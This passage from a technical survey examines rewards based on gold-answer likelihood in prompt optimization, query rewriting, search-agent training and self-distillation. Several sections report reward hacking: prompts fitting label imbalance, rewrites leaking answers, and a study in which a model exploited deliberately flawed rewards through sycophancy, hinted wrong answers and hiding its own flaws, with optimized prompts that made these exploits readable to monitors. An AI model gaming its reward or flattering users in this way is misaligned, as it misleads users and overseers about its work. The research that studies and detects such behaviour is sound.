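| B | 0.99 on nine, 0.30 on one | 9 | −1.29 |

A search by likelihood would choose prompt B, even though it gets one more question wrong than prompt A. To match B's total, prompt A would need to give every right answer a probability of about 0.88. Accuracy depends only on whether the probability of each right answer is above 0.5, while most of the difference in likelihood comes from how far above 0.5 those probabilities are on the questions the prompts get right.

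Choosing B may be reasonable. Prompt A gets every question right by a small margin, so it might get some slightly different questions wrong, while B's nine confident answers are more likely to stay right. The two prompts also differ in accuracy by only one question. Likelihood can distinguish between prompts that get the same number of questions right, which gives a search more information when examples are scarce.

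A confident mistake can reverse the choice. If B gave the gold answer a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.30 on the one question it gets wrong, its total would fall to −6.31 and the search would choose A. With only ten questions, the result can depend on a single mislabeled or unusual example.

### Likelihood and accuracy as search scores

Cho and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts across the six classification tasks, which cover film-review sentiment and relationships between pairs of texts. For each prompt, they computed two scores on the training examples, the log-likelihood of the gold labels and the accuracy, and then measured accuracy on test questions. On all six tasks, training log-likelihood correlated less strongly with test accuracy than training accuracy did. They describe the correlation for log-likelihood as weak on most tasks.

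They had planned to reward prompts for likelihood, but switched to the number of correct answers. Their final reward for a prompt $z$ is

$$R(z) = \Big(\epsilon + \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\{\hat y_i = y_i^*\}\Big)\, p_{\text{ref}}(z)$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the reward above zero, and $p_{\text{ref}}(z)$ is the probability a reference model gives to the prompt itself, which favors natural wording.

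This comparison is good evidence about classification with a few dozen examples, but it doesn't show that likelihood is uninformative. The sampled prompts also came from a language model asked to write instructions, before any optimization. A search would select prompts with higher scores, where either score could become less reliable.

Prompts optimized for accuracy overfit too. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), a language model proposes new prompts after seeing the scores of earlier ones, and training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy. In *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024), the correlation between training and validation accuracy was only 0.45 to 0.55 on two tasks. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that 17 prompts edited by an optimizer gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions but 5.2 on test questions, about a third less.

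One result supports choosing prompts by likelihood. In *Training Prompt Matters* (2026), fine-tuning with prompts that already made the training answers more likely tended to give better performance on other tasks. This may be because such prompts require smaller changes to the weights, which would do less damage to the model's other abilities. That advantage doesn't exist when the weights are frozen.

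### Surface cues

When the examples contain more of one label, a prompt can improve its score by making that label more likely for every input. Suppose five of six examples have the gold answer "yes", and compare a prompt that always gives "yes" a probability of 5/6 with one that gives every gold answer 0.6. The first has a total log-likelihood of −2.70 and the second −3.06, so the search picks the prompt that ignores the question. On a balanced test, the first prompt would get 50% of answers right, while the second could get all of them right if it worked as well as it did on the examples.

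Samples this uneven are common. If a task has equal numbers of each answer, six random examples will include at least five with the same label 22% of the time. Balancing the examples removes this particular advantage, because any extra probability for "yes" then hurts as many examples as it helps.

Different wordings of an answer also compete for probability. If the gold label is "yes", a model might instead write "Yes", "True" or the start of a sentence. Let $L$ be the set of accepted labels, and $P(L \mid \rho, x)$ their total probability. The log-likelihood then splits into two parts:

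$$\log P(y^* \mid \rho, x) = \underbrace{\log P(L \mid \rho, x)}_{\text{using an accepted label}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(y^* \mid \rho, x)}{P(L \mid \rho, x)}}_{\text{choosing the right one}}$$

A prompt can raise the first part just by making clear which words to use. The table gives an invented example for a question whose gold answer is "yes".

| Prompt | "yes" | "no" | Other text | Log-likelihood | Share of label probability on "yes" |
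|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 | −1.83 | 80% |
| D | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | −0.71 | 50% |

Prompt D has a much higher likelihood, but with it the model doesn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. This may partly explain the weak correlations that Cho and colleagues found. Their accuracy measure takes the more probable of the accepted labels and ignores the probability of all other text, which does affect the log-likelihood.

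Dividing the right answer's probability by the total probability of the accepted labels removes the effect of how likely the model is to use one of those labels at all. This works when the possible answers form a short list, but not for free-form answers, where nobody can list every acceptable wording. Sometimes the removed effect matters. If a program accepts only "yes" or "no", a prompt that gets the model to use those words makes it more useful, even though the prompt doesn't make it any better at choosing between them.

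A prompt can also contain the answers to the examples used to score it. The model that writes prompts for Cho and colleagues receives five training examples with their answers, and its best prompt for film reviews includes five labeled review snippets. Such examples can legitimately show a model how to do a task, but if the search scores the prompt on those same examples, the answers in the prompt raise its score. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* checked for copying by searching 19 prompts for eight-word sequences that also appear in the benchmark. It found none in 16 of them, but this check wouldn't catch a paraphrase.

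### A search that fits six examples

Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, ran a search that does use gold-answer likelihood. It looks for the prompt with the lowest value of

$$U(\rho) = -S(\rho) - \log P(\rho)$$

Here $S(\rho)$ is the total log-likelihood of the gold answers, as before, and $P(\rho)$ is the probability a language model gives to the prompt itself. The first term favors prompts that make the gold answers likely, and the second favors prompts that read like ordinary text. At each step, the method uses gradients to propose a replacement for one token. It usually accepts replacements that lower $U$ and sometimes accepts those that raise it. Eight copies of the search run at different "temperatures". The hotter copies accept more replacements that raise $U$, which lets them leave prompts that no single replacement can improve. The copies occasionally swap prompts, so a good prompt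 can reach the coolest copy, which supplies the final result.

The method was tested with Qwen2.5-7B on 24 small language tasks, with six examples per task and prompts from APE as starting points. Average test accuracy rose from 60.04% to 63.23%. Accuracy improved on 13 tasks, stayed the same on two and fell on nine. Accuracy on one task, naming the second letter of a word, rose by 53 points, which accounts for more than two thirds of the average gain.

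| Task | $U$ before | $U$ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second letter of a word | 178 | 91 | 10% | 63% |
| Same meaning of a word in two sentences | 236 | 129 | 8% | 34% |
| Picking out the animals in a list | 324 | 147 | 81% | 49% |
| Words starting with a given letter | 191 | 141 | 33% | 14% |
| Active to passive voice | 110 | 66 | 100% | 100% |

$U$ fell in every row, and the largest fall came with the largest loss of accuracy. Zhou and Ou report only the sum of the two terms, so part of each fall may come from more fluent prompts. They attribute the accuracy losses to overfitting. On the animal task, the new prompt specified words of "4-5 characters", a restriction that probably suited the six examples but not the test questions.

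The second row shows how much the output format can affect accuracy. Guessing between "same" and "not the same" should be right about half the time, so a score of 8% means most of the model's outputs weren't in the accepted form. The new prompt told the model to "simply type same", and accuracy rose to 34%. Most of that gain probably came from getting the model to use the expected words, since 34% is still worse than guessing.

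Some changes in accuracy are hard to reconcile with what the prompts mean. For the task of naming the larger of two animals, the search replaced a prompt about which animal is more intelligent with one about which of two numbers is more "significant", yet accuracy rose from 51% to 66%. For translation from English to French, the search corrected a prompt that had the languages reversed, but accuracy fell from 49% to 40%. The wording of a fluent prompt can therefore mislead readers about why it works.

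### Rewrites that give the answer away

Other methods write new text for each question instead of one prompt for the whole task. This allows a more direct shortcut, since the rewritten question can include the answer. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter model, the refiner, to rewrite questions for a separate frozen model, the solver. In one example, the refiner changes a request for the total of every multiple of 3 between 100 and 200 into a request for the sum of an arithmetic series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3.

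The refiner earns a binary reward if the solver gets the rewritten question right. Their method, ReQueR, then subtracts a penalty for rewrites that seem to give the answer away. With $x$ as the original question and $x'$ as the rewrite, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}\{\hat y = y^*\} - \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x') + \epsilon} > 5\right]$$

PPL is the perplexity of the gold answer under a judge model that reads only the question, with no reasoning before the answer. If the rewrite cuts this perplexity more than fivefold, the refiner loses one point, so its reward is 0 if the solver is right and −1 if the solver is wrong.

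Methods such as VeriFree reward a large rise in the gold answer's probability, but ReQueR treats such a rise as a sign of cheating, because a well-worded question should help the solver find the answer by reasoning. The answer should still be hard to predict from the question without that reasoning.

The penalty can miss leaks. If a one-token gold answer already has a probability of 0.3, its perplexity is 3.3. Perplexity can't go below 1, so even a rewrite that states the answer outright can't reduce it fivefold. When a question is hard, the penalty can also apply to a rewrite that doesn't leak the answer. Raising the probability of a one-token answer from 0.02 to 0.12 cuts its perplexity sixfold, but the answer remains unlikely.

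The refiner doesn't see the gold answer, so it can reveal the answer only by solving the problem itself, which it could also do after training. Writing its answer into the question would then help a weak solver if the refiner was right, but might mislead a stronger solver if the refiner was wrong. Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly early in training and later declined. The table shows final accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

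| Solver | MATH-500, with penalty | MATH-500, without | GSM-Plus, with penalty | GSM-Plus, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.4 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 53.3 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.0 | 81.2 | 85.4 | 83.8 |

The penalty adds between 0.6 and 2.2 points. Even without it, the rewrites helped all three solvers on both benchmarks. These results show a much smaller loss from leaking answers than the "catastrophic failure" with new solvers that Zhou, Cheng and colleagues warn about.

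Part of ReQueR's benefit may still come from the refiner doing some of the solving. ReQueR raised the average score over seven benchmarks by 7.2 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter solver and by only 1.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the much larger Qwen2.5-72B gained 3.2 points, so the benefit isn't limited to solvers weaker than the refiner.

EMO also revises the prompt for each question, using feedback from an external judge that has no gold answers. It instructs the judge not to reveal a final answer and uses a filter to reject revisions that appear to contain one. The filter looks for textual patterns, so it could miss a hint that rules out every option but one.

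### Reading the exploits

Once a search has found a shortcut, a written prompt has one possible advantage over trained weights, which is that people can read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether this helps them notice a model exploiting a faulty reward. They used GEPA, a method in which one language model reads another's attempts and rewards, then proposes a better prompt. They compared it with reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in three settings with deliberate flaws:

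- In multiple-choice questions, half the prompts contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and for those questions only the hinted answer earned a reward.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the reward favored agreeing with users who trusted AI, but not with skeptical ones.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to criticize its own solution, and a language model graded the result. Admitting to flaws could lower the grade.

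The first of these rewards checked whether the model's answer matched the rewarded one, and the other two used a language model as judge. None used gold-answer likelihood, but the first still resembles a gold-answer reward with wrong answers in the data, because the model learns to give whatever answer is stored.

Each time a model exploited the flaw, another language model judged whether the optimized prompt clearly described the exploit. For models trained by reinforcement learning, it judged the reasoning trace instead. Among models that cheated often, the prompts described the exploit more consistently than the traces did. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judgments 88% of the time. Having a language model delete the exploit instructions from the prompts reduced cheating and improved performance on the intended task, but lowered the reward.

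The comparison favors prompts in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without any reasoning, so the model had little need to mention them in its traces. In most of the GEPA runs, they also told the optimizer to look for exploits. They report that prompts were still easier to monitor even without that instruction.

This readability depends on how the search works. GEPA's optimizer has to write a strategy in words before the other model can follow it, and the same should hold if the score were gold-answer likelihood. A search that replaces individual tokens can produce prompts that don't describe a strategy. A reader can't find one in RLPrompt's gibberish, and the BayesPO prompt about "significant" numbers would suggest the wrong task.

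## Rewarding documents and search steps that make the right answer likely

A model that can search chooses part of its own context by writing a query, reading the documents that come back, and then searching again or answering. Training can reward each search by how much it raises the model's probability of the gold answer. If that probability is 0.2 before the documents arrive and 0.5 afterwards, the reward is the difference. This assumes that documents which make the right answer more probable are better evidence for it, which extends the second premise of the case for the target from reasoning to evidence.

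Atlas (2022) and REPLUG (2023) used the same idea to train retrievers, the programs that pick documents for a query. The language model computes how probable the right text is after each candidate document, and the retriever learns to prefer documents that make it more probable. In one version of Atlas, if the answer has a probability of 0.6 after one document, 0.3 after a second and 0.1 after a third, the retriever learns to give those documents probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search-agent methods below train the model that writes the queries and leave the retriever unchanged.

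### Turn rewards in IGPO

Many search agents get a reward only for their final answer. A good search then earns nothing if the model later draws the wrong conclusion. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, add a reward for every turn, where a turn consists of some reasoning, a query and the documents returned. Let $h_t$ be everything the model has written and read by the end of turn $t$. Their method, IGPO, takes the geometric mean of the gold answer's token probabilities at that point and rewards the change:

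$$p_t = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_j^* \mid x, h_t, y_{<j}^*)\Big)^{1/T}, \qquad r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

Before scoring, IGPO inserts a stock sentence stating that there is enough information to answer, so the gold answer appears where the model's own answer would. In the last turn, the model answers and gets a separate reward for word overlap with the gold answer.

Over $n$ search turns, all the intermediate values cancel:

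$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (p_t - p_{t-1}) = p_n - p_0$$

If $p$ starts at 0.20, falls to 0.05 after one search and rises to 0.70 after the next, the rewards are −0.15 and 0.65. Their sum is 0.50, the same as for a single search that raises $p$ from 0.20 to 0.70. The model therefore can't gain extra reward by lowering the probability and then restoring it. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, prove the same property for a reward based on log-probabilities. The total is the geometric-mean reward from earlier, with the score before any search as its baseline.

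IGPO then normalizes the rewards as GRPO does, but over all the turns in a group. The cancellation is no longer exact, and the number of turns starts to matter. A search that changes nothing gets a reward of 0, which is worse than average if the average is 0.1, discouraging searching, but better than average if the average is −0.1.

### Random documents as a control

IGPO's before-and-after comparison credits a turn with everything that changed, including the model's own reasoning and the wording of its query. The random-document baseline in *IG-Search* is meant to isolate the documents. It averages over $N = 3$ copies of the context, each with the documents and summary from a search on another question:

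$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y^* \mid C_t^{\text{real}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y^* \mid C_t^{\text{rand},j})$$

An example in the paper shows how much this removes. The question is who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology, and the gold answer is Maximilian Wundt. The gold answer's log-probability per token was −2.07 after the first search and −0.41 after the second, a rise of 1.66. With random documents in place of the second search's results, it was −1.15, so IG-Search credits the second search with only 0.74. The other 0.92 came from the rest of the turn, which included the query "Wilhelm Wundt father".

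The reward in both methods is called "information gain", but it isn't information gain in Shannon's sense, as *IG-Search* notes in a footnote. Shannon's quantity is the average reduction in entropy over all possible answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. A helpful page raises the gold answer to 0.9, and a misleading one lowers it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 in both cases, because both pages make the model more certain. The reward can distinguish the two pages because it depends on the gold answer's log-probability, which rises by 0.59 after the helpful page and falls by 1.61 after the misleading one.

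### Results from the original studies

*IG-Search* trained Qwen2.5-3B on two question-answering datasets and tested it on seven, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The search reward applies only to the query's tokens. The method ignores gains and losses smaller than 0.5 per answer token, shrinks larger losses to a tenth, and compresses gains above 3. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched a gold answer when one part of the method was changed at a time.

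| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full IG-Search | 43.0 |
| No reward for individual searches | 40.3 |
| Control with no documents at all | 40.3 |
| Control with the lowest-ranked documents for the same query | 41.4 |
| Losses at full strength | 39.1 |
| Small gains and losses kept | 41.6 |
| Reward not divided by query length | 40.8 |

Using an empty context as the control gave no benefit, which the paper attributes to the difference in length between a context with documents and one without. When the reward wasn't divided by query length, the model wrote needlessly long queries, which earned reward on more tokens.

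Penalizing bad searches at full strength did worse than using no search reward, because the model learned to avoid searching. Its average fell toward one search per question, compared with about 1.85 under the default settings. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, saw a similar effect with a different training method. When they applied a gain-based correction at full strength from the start, attempts shortened from 6.06 to 5.29 turns over the first 40 training steps.

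IG-Search still beat its closest baseline, AutoRefine, over three training runs, scoring 43.0 to 40.5. It led GiGPO, which compares searches made from similar states and doesn't use gold-answer likelihood, by only 0.9 points. But GiGPO's average depends heavily on one test with 125 questions, where it scored 64.1 to IG-Search's 42.4. On the other six tests, IG-Search was ahead by 4.7 points on average.

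Wang and colleagues report that IGPO is more accurate than a range of other search agents, with the largest improvements in smaller models. *IG-Search* cites an average word-overlap score of 0.489 for IGPO with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.518 for its own method. This is weak evidence about which reward works better, because IGPO used Google's search service, different training data and 16 attempts per question instead of 5.

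### Independent reruns of IGPO

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared IGPO with three other methods, using the same code, documents and 9,000 training questions for all four. One of these, Search-R1, rewards only the final answer. The table also includes IGPO runs from two studies that used it as a baseline for their own methods. Scores are comparable only within a row.

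| Study | Model | Final answer only | IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, native search format | 49.5 | 49.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, simple tags | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native search format | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simple tags | 39.6 | 38.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base model, simple tags | 45.5 | 29.7 |
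| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 36.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.9 | 53.0 |

IGPO's best lead in these reruns is 1.3 points, and its worst deficit is 15.8. Rewarding only the final answer gave the highest average of all four methods in three of the five settings that Zhao and colleagues tested. Doubling the batch size in the fourth setting raised the final-answer score from 39.6 to 44.9 and IGPO's from 38.1 to 42.6, so small differences in their table mean little. The two large losses are harder to explain this way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base model uses its context too poorly for its probabilities to reliably show what a search contributed. After IGPO training, the model made only one search per question, much like the agents that learned to avoid penalties.

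Their version of IGPO rewards the change in log-probability, whereas the first version of the IGPO paper uses the change in probability. The logarithm magnifies drops to very low probabilities, so their version penalizes a distracting page much more heavily, which may explain some of the losses.

On Qwen3-8B, IGPO had the opposite effect on searching. In a test on 2,000 further questions, the IGPO model made three searches per question, while the model rewarded only for its final answer made two. Of the documents the IGPO model found, 40% overlapped with earlier results, compared with 4% for the other model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward for each search, which dominates the update when the final answer is wrong. The normalization described above could also contribute, though they didn't test it. The IGPO model still answered more of these questions correctly, 66.1% compared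 with 64.0%.

### A useful search that lowered the score

A case published by Hu and colleagues shows how the measure can go wrong. Their method uses several answers sampled from the model as targets instead of gold answers, so the case illustrates the measure but isn't a result for IGPO or IG-Search. The question was "When is Zeinab Jammeh's husband's birthday?", and the targets were two ways of writing the same correct date, "25 May 1965" and "May 25, 1965".

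The top result of the first search was a page about the wrong person, the chemist Ahmed Zewail. Below it were pages about Yahya Jammeh, one of which said that he had married Zeinab. The model worked out from these pages that Jammeh was the husband and searched for his date of birth. The second search returned a page that gave the date as 25 May 1965, and the model answered correctly. The table shows the reward that each search would receive for the target "25 May 1965" under each form of the reward, without normalization.

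| Point in the attempt | Mean log-probability | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −2.05 | – | – |
| After the first search | −5.78 | −3.73 | −0.126 |
| After the second search | −5.44 | +0.34 | +0.001 |

The two searches gave the model everything it needed, yet their rewards total −3.39 in log-probability, or −0.12 in probability. Dividing the credit differently between the searches wouldn't help, because the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, and the final score was too low.

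Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to the page about Zewail and the limited recovery to the second wording of the date. The second explanation doesn't fit their numbers, since the wording that appeared on the page also rose by only 0.34. The target became likely only once the model had written out its answer. A reward measured right after the documents arrive can therefore miss evidence that the model will use correctly after a little more reasoning.

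### Pages that mislead the measure

The second premise can also fail in the other direction, when a page contains the answer without supporting it. Suppose the question is who directed *Forrest Gump*, and the gold answer, Robert Zemeckis, has a probability of 0.05 per token with random documents. A film festival guest list that includes his name might raise this to 0.25, and a page about the making of the film might raise it to 0.80. These numbers are invented, but a name is generally easier for a model to predict once it has appeared in the text. If the reward is the increase in log probability per token, it would be 1.61 for the guest list and 2.77 for the page about the film, so the list would get 58% as much reward as the page. Using the change in probability instead would reduce that to 27%.

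*IG-Search*'s control doesn't remove this credit, because documents for other questions will rarely contain the name. A stricter control would use documents that mention the same name in an unrelated context. Neither *IG-Search* nor Zhao and colleagues tested such documents. *IG-Search* measures search quality by the share of searches whose documents contain the gold answer, which would count the guest list as a success.

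The closest evidence comes from questions whose supporting documents annotators had marked. At each step of an attempt, Zhao and colleagues compared the trained model's query with the untrained model's query from the same search history. After IGPO training, the queries retrieved 43.1% of the supporting documents, compared with 43.6% for the untrained model. Training on the final answer alone lowered the share from 41.7% to 37.2%, while GiGPO raised it from 40.0% to 49.6%. By this measure, IGPO's reward for the gold answer's likelihood didn't teach the model to find better evidence.

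Searches that raise the gold answer's likelihood tend to precede correct answers. Li and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter teacher score a smaller model's searches. The final answer was right 87.5% of the time when the first search raised the likelihood, but 54.3% of the time when a later search did. This only weakly supports the premise, since a page that merely names the gold answer could also lead the model to repeat it and be marked correct.

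Accurate pages can also lower the score. In another example from *IG-Search*, the question was when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the model could already give the correct answer, 1889. The search returned a page that correctly gave 1887 as the start of construction and 1889 as the end. The log-probability of "1889" was −0.42 with this page and −0.18 with random documents, so a good search would have received a penalty.

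In about 27% of searches during training, the gold answer's log-probability per token was more than 0.5 lower with the retrieved documents than with random ones. The paper doesn't distinguish poor queries from good pages that the model misread. Li and colleagues provide a rough indication, finding that 23.8% of first searches that lowered the likelihood still led to a correct final answer.

When a model can answer from memory, as in the Eiffel Tower example, documents can raise the likelihood of the right answer only a little, and small changes mostly reflect distraction. IG-Search partly handles this with a rule that ignores small changes. If the gold answer already has a per-token probability above 0.61 with random documents, no search can raise its log-probability by 0.5, so none can earn a positive reward. Removing the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

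The model's memory also distorts rewards for the final answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The model rewarded for its final answers still got 1,697 of these right at least once in eight attempts, including 831 that it got right every time. On the other 866, training rewarded some attempts over others even though none could have found the full evidence.

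Adding the missing documents raised the scores of both IGPO and the final-answer method from 43.7 to over 49, a gain far larger than any advantage IGPO showed in the reruns. When the unanswerable questions were instead removed from training, IGPO beat the final-answer method by 1.0 point with one version of Wikipedia and 1.8 with the other. Missing evidence may therefore have hidden a small benefit from rewarding individual searches. *IG-Search* also used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and trained partly on one of the affected datasets, so its results may have the same problem.

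The likelihood can also guide training without serving as the main reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, use it to choose which partly finished attempts to continue. They favor attempts whose documents have made the gold answer more likely, but reward completed attempts for the correctness of their final answers. A page that only names the answer can therefore lead to extra attempts, but it doesn't directly earn a reward in completed ones. It can still earn one in attempts that stop before reaching an answer, because their reward is based on likelihood. Compared with the strongest competing method, they report average gains of 2.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

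## Self-distillation from a copy that has seen the answer

The rewards covered so far score a text by how probable it makes the gold answer. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model sees that answer, or a full solution, and then scores the reasoning of the model being trained, called the student. The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from text it generated itself. The student gets a training signal at every token instead of one reward per attempt, and the method needs neither a verifier nor a larger model. The method's value depends on the fourth premise of the case for the target, because the student has to work without the solution after training.

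### How the copy trains the student

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of work up to August 2026, describe the procedure that *Self-Distilled Reasoner* introduced:

1. The student reads the question and writes an attempt of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the question, the reference solution, an instruction to reason for itself, and the student's attempt. It writes nothing, but at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token, of which there are about 150,000.
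3. The training program compares the teacher's distribution $p_T$ with the student's distribution $p_S$ at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_t = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$. It caps the contribution of any single token $v$ and averages over positions.
4. An update to the student's weights reduces this average. The teacher doesn't change.

Without the cap, the update changes the student's logit for each token in proportion to $p_T(v) - p_S(v)$. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.3 and "so" 0.7, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.116, and the update lowers the logit for "wait" and raises the logit for "so", each in proportion to 0.2.

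The method takes little compute because the model makes only one short attempt at each question. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared 50 training steps of self-distillation with 50 of GRPO on the same mathematics problems. On Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation took 0.66 GPU-hours and raised accuracy on four competitions from 34.0% to 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and raised it to 37.1%. On Qwen3-8B, however, self-distillation lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 60.8%, while GRPO lowered it only to 63.4%.

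### What an ideal teacher would reward

The following derivation connects self-distillation to gold-answer rewards by assuming an ideal teacher. Let $\pi_0$ be the frozen starting model. By Bayes' rule, its distribution over traces once the gold answer is known is

$$q(z) = \pi_0(z \mid x, y^*) = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x)\,\pi_0(y^* \mid x, z)}{\pi_0(y^* \mid x)}$$

Now suppose that the teacher follows $q$ exactly, and that training minimizes the student's divergence from it. Substituting $q$ into the definition of the divergence gives

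$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_0(y^* \mid x, z)\big] + \log \pi_0(y^* \mid x)$$

Because the last term doesn't depend on the student, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the log-probability reward with a frozen scorer and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In an earlier example, a model wrote a sound trace half the time and a flawed one half the time, and the gold answer "8" had a probability of 0.8 after the sound trace and 0.1 after the flawed one. The ideal teacher would write the sound trace 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05) = 89% of the time. With the reward alone, it would write the sound trace every time, but the penalty keeps the flawed trace at 11%.

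The same rule applies to single tokens:

$$\log \frac{q(z_t \mid z_{<t})}{\pi_0(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})} = \log \pi_0(y^* \mid x, z_{\le t}) - \log \pi_0(y^* \mid x, z_{<t})$$

The probabilities on the right are averages over all the ways the model might finish the trace. A token gets credit for how much it raises the chance of reaching the gold answer. Over a whole trace, these credits add up to the gold answer's final log-probability minus its initial one, as with IGPO's rewards for search turns. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar identity for privileged information in general, under some modeling assumptions.

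The derivation uses the divergence of the student from the teacher (reverse KL), whereas *Self-Distilled Reasoner* uses the divergence of the teacher from the student (forward KL). Both are zero when the two distributions match, but they lead to different compromises when the student can't match the teacher. In tests by Li, Xue and colleagues, neither direction was better for every model. Qwen3-4B lost 4.4 points with forward KL and 30.3 with reverse KL, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 9.6 with forward KL and 1.2 with reverse KL.

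### Why a prompted copy is not an exact posterior

In practice, the teacher is a network with a solution pasted into its prompt, and its probabilities need not obey Bayes' rule. Unrelated text would not change an exact posterior. To test whether this holds for real teachers, Li, Xue and colleagues replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt with an unrelated solved problem. Across ten models, this shifted the teacher's predictions more than the correct final answer did. The average divergence from the student was 0.054 with the unrelated problem and 0.016 with the correct final answer.

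An exact posterior given a wrong answer should favor traces that lead to that answer. Yet when the researchers gave the teacher wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B reached 40.8% or 42.2% accuracy, depending on how they chose those answers. With correct answers it reached 39.9%, up from 34.0% before training. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse with either kind. The length limit may be part of the reason. These models wrote over 18,000 tokens per problem before training, so the first 1,024 tokens of an attempt often come long before the answer matters.

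The prompt also changes the teacher's style. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write long traces, and a non-thinking mode. When a non-thinking teacher rated a thinking student, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 36.6% on average over three model sizes, and responses became 26% shorter. Pairing a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student raised accuracy in thinking mode to 56.2%. But accuracy still reached 55.4% when the teacher saw no solution, so most of that gain came from the teacher's mode.

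### Students that cite a missing solution

Yang and colleagues found a clear case in which privileged information reached the student's own writing. After self-distillation, a model given only the question wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", though it had no reference solution. Distilling from an exact posterior couldn't have taught the model to do this, because the posterior only reweights traces that the starting model might already write, and the starting model would be very unlikely to cite a reference solution it hadn't been given.

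References of this kind became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The gap between student and teacher shrank briefly and then stayed near its initial level. It kept shrinking when the teacher was a separate model given only the same input as the student.

Part of the decline may come from the training settings. In the main experiments, self-distillation used ten times the learning rate of GRPO, following its original implementation. It still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on five tests of reasoning about images from 51.5 to 52.5 in those experiments, while GRPO raised it to 53.9.

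### The mutual-information argument

Yang and colleagues explain the decline by what the student can't know. Let $R$ be the privileged information and $Y_t$ the next token. They prove that the self-distillation loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

$\mathcal{L}^*$ measures how far the student is from the teacher's average prediction over the solutions it might have been shown. The second term is the mutual information between the next token and the solution, given the question $X$ and the text so far. It measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on which solution it was shown, and no change to the student can reduce it.

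Suppose a geometry problem has two good solutions, an algebraic one that begins with "Let" and one with a diagram that begins with "Draw", and both are equally likely to be in the dataset. The teacher gives "Let" a probability of 0.9 if it has read the algebraic solution and 0.1 if it has read the other. A student that sees only the question minimizes its average loss by giving each word a probability of 0.5. That loss is 0.368, which equals the mutual information.

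Since that term is constant, it doesn't affect the average gradient. But each update uses particular solutions. At the student's best setting, an example with the algebraic solution pushes "Let" up with a strength of 0.4, and one with the diagram pushes it down by the same amount. These pushes are small compared with the useful part of the gradient early in training, but they dominate once the student is close to the teacher's average. Yang and colleagues argue that the pushes don't fully cancel, and that the student gradually learns which question goes with which solution.

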